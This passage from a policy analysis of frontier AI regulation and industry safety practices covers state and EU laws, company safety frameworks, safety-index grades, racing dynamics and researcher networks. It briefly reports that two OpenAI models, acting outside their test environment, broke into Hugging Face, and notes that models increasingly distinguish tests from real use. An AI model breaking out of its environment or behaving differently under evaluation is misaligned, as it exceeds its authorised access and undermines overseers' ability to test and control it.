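The rules only partly cover purely internal work. In New York and Illinois, a company must publish the report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for months without publishing any test results for it. Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. Those summaries are confidential, so other companies can't learn from them.

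Regulators may also learn late what happens inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting outside their test environment, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who leads on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

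### How one market's rule reaches companies elsewhere

These laws apply to companies that do business in the jurisdiction, wherever they are headquartered. The EU's Act covers foreign providers that offer models in Europe. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are available in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

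A rule can also change what a company does in places where the rule has no legal force. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". Companies follow a large market's strict rule everywhere if they can't afford to leave that market and running two versions of the product would cost too much. Dangerous-capability testing fits this description well, because a company that tests a model before selling it in France has also tested the model it sells in India. The effects of a publication requirement spread even more easily, because anyone in Beijing can read a framework that a company posted online to comply with California law.

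Other duties are easier to confine to one place. A company can send incident reports only to EU regulators, or switch on a safeguard only for European users. It can also keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that sells only in its home country has even less reason to follow foreign rules, and regulators have little power over a company with no staff or revenue in their jurisdiction.

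Legislators also copy each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would accept a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Such copying spares companies from conflicting duties, but it also repeats the gaps. For example, a model below California's threshold is also below the thresholds in the other two states.

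### Frozen methods and paperwork

Critics of regulation say that the methods are too immature to write into law. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but that waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed to serious harm. For example, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test that worked when it became law might reveal little two years later, and companies would still have to run it. Industry groups think the EU has already gone too far. An official of the trade association CCIA Europe called the final Code overly prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

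Rules may also encourage companies to produce good documents rather than adopt good practices. All three state laws let the authorities fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most frameworks already used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and that such wording limits what a regulator can verify. According to an open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and summarised by Uuk, the most demanding EU duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to check them.

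Defenders of regulation answer that a rule can require disclosure and let companies choose the method. The state laws list ten topics that a framework must address, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators, but don't prescribe any particular test. Signatories to the EU Code may replace a listed method with another that works at least as well, and must keep their frameworks up to date with the state of the art. Companies can therefore adopt a better test without waiting for a new law, and in the three states they must publish enough for rivals to see roughly what they do.

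This reply answers the objection about frozen methods better than the one about paperwork, because a company that can choose its own method can choose a poor one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a step from self-reporting to outside verification. The audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak one. The EU can go further, since the Code sets standards of scientific rigour for tests and the Commission can itself evaluate models, but this involves more of the detailed prescription that industry dislikes.

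The rules are weakest for the practices that burden companies most. None of the three state laws requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. If a company commits to a pause in its framework, breaking that commitment is a violation, but the company can remove the commitment first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU Code must decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria they write themselves, and add safeguards if the risks are not acceptable.

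## The views that competition spreads safety practices or wears them down

When the law leaves a decision to AI companies, their rivals may influence it. Some people expect competition to spread safety practices, and others expect it to weaken them. Both groups think AI companies watch each other closely, but they disagree about which behaviour the companies copy.

### The race to the top

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had achieved since 2023. One original hope for the policy was a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. In this argument, a leading company adopts a practice and announces it. Engineers elsewhere can then ask their managers why they don't do the same, or leave for the company that does. Corporate customers can ask for the practice in contract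 negotiations, and reporters can point out its absence when they cover a launch. Under these pressures, rivals eventually lose more by refusing the practice than by adopting it.

Concern for reputation can spread a safety practice only if outsiders can see whether a company follows it. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but hardly any outsiders can tell a careful search for dangerous abilities from a careless one, so a company earns about the same credit for either. Reputation should therefore spread published frameworks more easily than skill at testing for those abilities.

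Anthropic presents the framework as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months".

| Date | What companies did | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published the first framework | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published a trial version of its own | The summit had just taken place |
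| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published one | Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta published one, and xAI a draft | The Seoul promise fell due |
| November 2025 | At least 12 companies had published or announced one | EU duties had begun, and California's were two months away |
| First half of 2026 | Five companies published new or fuller versions | EU enforcement was due in August |

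The best evidence for a race to the top is that the first frameworks appeared before any law required one. From May 2024, promises to governments and then legal deadlines explain the spread at least as well as competition does. The Future of Life Institute linked the 2026 updates to the approaching deadlines. OpenAI (2026) said that the additional framework it published that May was meant to explain how its practices aligned with Californian and European requirements.

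Some companies have also not followed the example of others. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no published safety framework in July 2026, and Mistral needed to publish a full one. Z.ai and Mistral had both promised in Seoul to publish one.

Anthropic's other example is a costlier practice. To comply with its own policy, it built classifiers, filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on safeguards that include these classifiers in May 2025, and says some other companies have since introduced similar filters. That is adoption in practice, but companies whose tests revealed the same danger might have built the same filters without Anthropic's example.

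Anthropic thought these safeguards had been practical for a company acting alone, but doubted this would be true of the ones it would need for more dangerous models. It cited the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently achieve the strictest level of security against theft by the most capable states. If no company can put such safeguards in place alone, one company's example will do little to spread them.

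### How public ratings are meant to work

Ratings are meant to make careful and careless companies easier to tell apart. The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence on 37 indicators and grade each company in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They grade against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle get an A.

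| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one rose and four fell. Part of the fall may come from a change in grading, since the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026. The longer trend looks better for the leaders, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved up since the first edition in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

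In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a "clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the rest. In July the top three all scored above 2, while five of the other six scored below 0.9. If reputation made careless companies catch up, the gap should shrink. Ratings may mainly affect companies that already rely on a reputation for care, which would explain the pattern.

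Meta's improvement is the most promising sign that companies respond to the index. Meta failed in 2024, then rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, with credit for a more detailed framework. Five companies, including Meta and Z.ai, also filled in the institute's survey, so they evidently thought the grade worth some effort. But Meta's new framework came out just as the legal deadlines approached, so the law may have prompted it. The evidence would be more convincing if companies improved faster on points that the index grades and no law covers than on points that nobody grades.

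A newer rating is aimed at customers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that scores models instead of companies. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common tricks. The index also measures whether the model answers harmless questions, so a developer can't score well by making a model refuse everything. Buyers can use the scores to compare models directly. But a developer could raise a model's score by training better refusals, without looking for the dangerous abilities that the refusals are supposed to contain.

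### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Even Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, doubts that reputation is enough. In December 2025 he told the Los Angeles Times that the lack of regulation had put AI companies in a "race to the bottom". The companies also recognise this danger, and some acknowledge it in their frameworks.

OpenAI announced the plainest such clause on 15 April 2025: "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..." The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day.

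The clause is based on marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds to what people can already do. If someone can learn how to make a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards on the same information prevent less harm. That is sometimes true, but under this reasoning the least careful developer decides when everyone else may relax their safeguards. If "more protective" means stricter than that developer, the last condition limits the damage, though OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly stricter.

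In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but many readers had understood the pledge as unconditional.

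The replacement is an appendix on competitors. In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that most worries people who fear a race to the bottom. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

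The same appendix also contains a small race-to-the-top commitment. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. Anthropic doesn't have to delay a launch to do so, and the commitment has no effect if competitors keep their safeguards secret.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is strongest for a company whose research actually makes other companies' models safer. But any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers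 wanted Anthropic to reverse the change.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But no company offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that their support depended on several well-resourced companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

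### Learning or drift

Companies may also lower their standards without deciding to. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, and each flight that returned safely made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail, but by then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

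Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift, and find signs of each at AI companies:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI, a test that might delay a release threatens a company's position against its rivals.
- Past success gives false reassurance, as when a company treats an uneventful launch as proof that its tests were good enough.
- Ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. A safety team may record a problem but have no authority to stop a launch.
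- Outside oversight weakens. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

A company that loosens its framework may be drifting, or it may have learned that an old rule was pointless. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference across many revisions, but they do not carry it out. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, such as an incident or a surprising test result. If they are drifting, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the wording should become more permissive over time. The researchers say they "cannot offer a smoking gun", because the full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster, and the evidence so far also fits companies that are adapting sensibly.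 Their historical cases all ended badly, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident.

Some recent changes look like learning. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes went beyond wording, since the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said it required stronger safeguards.

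Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment looks more like drift. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But it also gave a reason based on experience. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A threshold is a poor trigger for a pause if nobody can clearly say that a model has crossed it.

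A third change is harder to classify. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders, and it put the standard into effect the same month. The company said the main threats it had in mind did not depend on insiders stealing a model. That may be right, but the timing would also fit a company easing a requirement just before having to meet it. This could happen without a rival launching anything, so a test that looked only for competitive events could miss this kind of pressure.

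AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will follow some rival's launch by a few weeks, so researchers using this test would also have to show that loosening is more common after launches than at other times. They would also have to decide how to count a rival's model that reveals a new danger, since its release both adds competitive pressure and provides new safety information.

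### A race between safe and unsafe developers

The engineers and managers who approved the *Challenger* launch believed it was safe. Game theorists study a simpler case, in which developers copy whatever works best for them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race among development teams that either always take safety precautions or never do. Each team competes separately with each of its neighbours in a network.

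A safe team pays a cost $c$ in each round and needs $W$ rounds to finish. An unsafe team pays nothing and works $s$ times as fast. The two rivals share sales worth $b$ each round in proportion to their speed, but with probability $p_{fo}$ customers find out that an unsafe team has skipped precautions and buy nothing from it that round. Whoever finishes first wins a prize $B$, and rivals who finish together split it. An unsafe team's work ends, with probability $p_r$, in a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

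Suppose that $c = 1$, $b = 4$, $B = 10{,}000$, $W = 100$ and $s = 1.5$, and that discovery and disaster each have a probability of one half. Two safe teams split the prize and the sales, so each earns, per round:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{2 \times 100} + \frac{4}{2} - 1 = 51$$

An unsafe team facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. It also averages 1.2 a round in sales, after allowing for discovery, but keeps its gains only half the time:

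$$0.5 \times \left(\frac{1.5 \times 10{,}000}{100} + 1.2\right) = 75.6$$

| A team's average earnings per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Team is unsafe | 75.6 | 38.25 |

A team does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe teams each do worse than two safe ones. This conflict depends on the risk of disaster, $p_r$. When the prize is large and close, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/s$, or 0.33 here. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe gains by choosing safety only if $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/(3s)$, or 0.78. Between those values, teams would be better off if all were safe, but they tend to become unsafe.

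Cimpeanu and colleagues then let the teams imitate each other. A randomly chosen team repeatedly compared its total earnings with a random neighbour's, and usually copied the neighbour if the neighbour was earning more. In a uniform network, where every team competed with every other, unsafe development took over across most of the range between 0.33 and 0.78. Placing the teams on a grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference.

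Unsafe development became less common across most of the range in uneven networks, where most of the 1,000 teams had only a few links and a few hubs had very many. This was particularly true where a team's neighbours were also linked to each other, but unsafe development did not disappear.

The payoffs above suggest why hubs matter. An unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 20 × 75.6 = 1,512 per round, far more than a neighbour with only a few links, so its neighbours copy it. Once they are all unsafe too, the hub earns only 20 × 38.25 = 765, less than the 20 × 51 = 1,020 it would earn if it and all its neighbours were safe.

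The researchers also made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best-connected teams, or hubs. When the prize was close and $p_r$ was 0.5, converting the hubs sharply increased safety among the other teams. In a much longer race, one permanently safe team in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers. But in the uniform network, making 10% of teams permanently safe had very little effect on the others. When the researchers divided each team's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of an uneven network almost vanished, so the result depends on hubs earning more because they have more links.

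Frontier AI probably doesn't have the helpful kind of network. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index mostly compete with all the others, which resembles the uniform case. The wider industry, where many small firms look to a few large ones, may be closer to an uneven network.

The formulas also imply that ratings should have more influence on companies that depend on today's customers than on companies that think a decisive lead is within reach. In the example, if customers always discovered unsafe work, an unsafe team facing a safe one would still earn 75 per round instead of 75.6, because discovery would reduce its sales but not take away the prize. If the race lasted a million rounds and $p_r$ were 0.3, the same team would earn 1.69 per round if customers never found out, but only 0.85 if they found out half the time. A safe team in its place would earn about 1.01.

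In the model, a disaster harms only the teams that took the risk. Including harm to the public would make safety the better collective choice at lower levels of risk. Any team can become safe at once by paying the cost, without having to learn new skills. Teams cannot negotiate or respond to a particular rival, so the model excludes both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards. Cimpeanu and colleagues expected such conditional strategies to change little when the prize is close, at least in uniform networks, but to matter more in a long race.

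## Whether AI research networks are connected enough to carry practices

In the simulated race, the shape of the network affected how many teams took precautions. Two studies have mapped parts of the real network of AI researchers by recording who writes papers with whom, and their results seem to conflict. One found two camps whose members mostly write with others in their own camp, while the other found a single community that includes almost everyone.

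### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The two camps are AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers try to keep advanced systems reliable and under human control, and many worry about catastrophes that have not happened yet. Ethics researchers focus on harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software, and on who should answer for them. Some ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from these existing harms. Critics of the ethics camp reply that demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

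AI safety and AI ethics researchers both test AI systems, so each group has methods the other could use. Safety researchers attack a model to bring out its worst behaviour, while ethics researchers audit systems for bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups work together.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, the keywords found most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so the researchers used a language model to remove papers on other subjects based on their titles and abstracts. Its decisions closely matched those of two human checkers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

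Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and left anyone with only one paper off the author map.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
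| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Their main result was that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within a camp, a measure of homophily, the tendency to work with people of one's own kind. They also counted the steps between pairs of authors, where co-authors are one step apart and a co-author's co-author is two steps away.

| Share of pairs connected within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
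|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller kept the network fixed and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors to see what chance alone would produce. On average, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other after shuffling, compared with 16.9% with the real labels.

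### How deep the divide goes

The distances suggest a modest divide. Within five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a given safety author than to reach another ethics author, so part of the apparent gap comes from loose connections among ethics researchers themselves. By seven steps, the difference between cross-camp and within-camp pairs is no longer statistically significant. But five steps is a long way for a practice to travel. If a method had an even chance of being passed on at each of the five steps, it would reach the far end about 3% of the time.

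The more striking figure, 83.1%, depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed authors, who make up half the network. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own camp. For every 100 links between the camps, those shares imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, fall within a camp. This calculation works only if every researcher counted belongs to one camp or the other.

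The calculation behind these figures must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a camp. Coauthors share a paper, so one can't have written only on safety and the other only on ethics. Without the mixed authors, there would be no links between the camps. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned these authors, and a different rule could change the result considerably.

The method also creates some of the homophily. Everyone who wrote a joint paper is assigned the same keywords from it, so co-authors tend to get similar labels even if they had no preference for similar collaborators. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, which makes the real network look more divided than the shuffled one.

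Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They still lay on 52.9% of such paths after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration reflects a network in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, whatever their field. The network relies on these people unusually heavily, since their share fell to 38.3% when Roytburg and Miller kept each author's number of links but randomised the partners.

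When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8%, and it rose to 90.7% without the top 400, so losing prominent researchers would widen the divide, though not suddenly. The fall to zero in the share of paths running through the top 1%, which they took as a sign of fragility, is weaker evidence. It also happened in both random comparisons, probably because the 100 authors removed included the top 1%.

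The study also leaves out journals, companies' technical reports, and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). These omissions matter a great deal for dangerous-capability testing, because companies describe much of it in system cards. A tester at Anthropic who writes only for system cards would not appear on the map.

Researchers who never work together may still study the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to people who cannot appeal an automated decision, and only safety researchers paid much attention to AI agents that collude. But both groups worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and malicious use. The two sets of papers have become more similar over time, mainly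 because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers, though this may only be because AI writing tools are making everyone's prose more alike.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the camps can attend the same conference and still misunderstand each other, so that one reinvents what the other already knows. They recommend working together on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. Benchmarks would be a natural place to start, since a method for detecting test questions that have leaked into a model's training data is equally useful for measuring bias and for measuring hacking skill.

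### A map of safety research alone

Doctoral students at Columbia University, including Anna Thieser, mapped AI safety without trying to cover ethics. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, aiming to include the work people in the field consider most important, and checked their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

More than 95% of these authors were linked to one another through chains of co-authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but they were much less central in the network than the leading universities because their researchers worked less with outsiders.

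People who had worked in more than one place connected much of the network. Fewer than 10% of authors listed different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the leading brokers, the authors who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. Most had changed institutions in mid-career. Part of this result is automatic, because an author needs at least two papers in the collection either to list different affiliations or to connect people who have not written together. A comparison limited to authors with several papers would be fairer.

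Other researchers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that trains safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another noted that the collection reflected the tastes of a few people and online forums. Fellowships might also make universities look more central than they are, since a student who does a project with a company mentor may still list her university on the paper.

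The Columbia students agreed that they should compare their results with a larger collection. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they had not chosen papers by keyword, because they feared this would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. Both methods are biased. Keyword searches include papers by people who hardly think of themselves as safety researchers, while a hand-picked canon favours famous papers, which often have long author lists that connect many people at once.

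### How both studies can be right

A network can be connected even if very few links join its groups. Suppose two laboratories each have 50 researchers, everyone has written a paper with each of their own colleagues, and one researcher at the first laboratory has written a paper with one at the second. All 100 researchers belong to one connected component, but only one of the 2,451 links joins the two laboratories. News of a new safety test could spread across that link, but adoption probably could not if people take up the test only after several contacts encourage them.

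The studies also cover different people. Roytburg and Miller looked for a gap between safety and ethics research, while the Columbia students looked at the best-known safety work. Safety researchers could be well connected with each other but poorly connected with ethics researchers. Neither study followed a practice through its network.

### People who change jobs

Job moves may spread more know-how than joint papers do. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research that found companies gained technical knowledge by hiring engineers from firms that had more of it, and that legal restrictions on changing jobs affected how much companies could learn from outside.

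AI companies often hire from each other. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the data firm Zeki (Fortune, 2026). Movement between companies has been very uneven, though. An analysis by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely in the case of DeepMind (Fortune, 2025).

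If staff bring safety practices with them, these moves mostly benefit the company that already has the best safety grade from the Future of Life Institute, and do less for the companies with the most to learn. However, the figures cover technical staff in general, and safety testers' moves may follow a different pattern.

A new employer also decides whether to use what a recruit knows. Lilian Weng oversaw safety research at OpenAI before she co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. Her safety experience could be valuable in that job, though the work differs from running safety tests.

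Some people move between other kinds of organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a major funder of safety research to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

### Fellowships

Fellowships deliberately connect newcomers with experienced researchers. At MATS, fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a project with a mentor, often someone from an AI company, and can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. This is close to an apprenticeship, which suits teaching knowledge that is hard to write down.

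According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in its program since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and several universities. One former fellow worked for METR as a contractor, testing GPT-4 before its release, and later built an automated tool for attacking models. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

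These are the programme's own figures, and "working in AI safety" covers many kinds of work. Among one group of 2024 fellows who stayed for the extension, 61% were working full-time on safety within five months. But 33% were doing independent research and 22% were studying for a doctorate, while only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. Fellows doing independent research or a doctorate might carry a practice into a company years later, or never. A few alumni also help make models more capable. In 2024 MATS reported that two were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model.

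Fellows choose to apply, so many would probably have entered the field anyway. The best evidence that MATS spreads practices would come from comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place, to see whether the fellows' later employers were more likely to adopt the methods of the fellows' mentors. MATS is growing to three groups a year in 2026, which should make this comparison easier.

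### Evaluators who work with several developers

An outside evaluator can connect companies that would never write a paper together, because what it learns from testing one company's models can help it test another's more thoroughly. For example, testers at the US AI Safety Institute with access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could improve their own list of things to try as they test each company's models, without revealing either company's secrets.

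Outside reviewers can also change what a company does. In 2026 OpenAI widened its internal monitoring of AI systems after outside researchers reported gaps in it. Finding those gaps required access to the company's own systems, so a general academic paper on monitoring could hardly have identified them.

Evaluators who work with every developer can also spread mistakes, since all the developers that relied on METR would share its blind spots. They also have reason to stay on good terms with developers, who can usually refuse them access. Confidentiality agreements may prevent evaluators from telling one developer what they learned at another, even about safety.

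People who work on AI safety often know each other already. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. These moves help spread knowledge between companies, non-profits and government. They also create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, although the people Transformer interviewed generally thought their colleagues acted in good faith.

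Many of these organisations depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of powerful AI. A shared funder can introduce its grantees to each other and encourage them to adopt a good practice, but it can also steer them all towards the same idea. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

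### What separates companies from universities

University and company researchers write fewer papers together than their numbers would suggest. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and asked how many would have had authors from both if people had formed teams at random. For a paper with $k$ authors, the chance is:

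$$P(k) = 1 - p_A^{\,k} - p_I^{\,k}$$

Here $p_A$ is the share of authors who work at universities and $p_I$ the share who work in industry. The formula subtracts the chance that every author is an academic and the chance that every author works in industry. Maganur and Kejriwal's figures imply that about 72% of authors were academics and 28% worked in industry, so a random team of five would include both about 81% of the time.

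Only 15% to 25% of papers in a typical month had authors from both. After allowing for team sizes, that was 0.23 to 0.37 times the rate expected by chance. Correcting for the many papers that had authors with unclear employers raised the range to between 0.33 and 0.47. The ratio showed no lasting rise over the five years.

Random mixing is a demanding standard because researchers tend to write with people in the same building. A paper by five colleagues from one university department counts as evidence of a divide in this calculation, even if they talk to companies every week. The number of papers known to have authors from both sectors nearly tripled, from 2,528 in 2021 to 7,441 in 2025. That growth in links may matter more for spreading a practice than the unchanged ratio.

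Universities usually take the lead when they collaborate with companies on AI research. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found this pattern in papers from two major conferences between 2010 and 2023. Those papers covered AI in general, though, and safety research on unreleased models faces extra obstacles.

Access is one obstacle, because only the developer can let researchers study a closed model's internal workings or test the model before release. Computing power is another, since training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. University researchers can still test small or open-weight models, but they may not know whether a method that works on those will work on the largest ones. Some company employees told Transformer that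 they had little more access than academics.

Higher pay draws researchers from universities to companies. A typical doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. When a researcher leaves for a company, the university loses someone who could have taught her skills to students. Other researchers may also find it harder to learn from her, because companies restrict what their staff publish.

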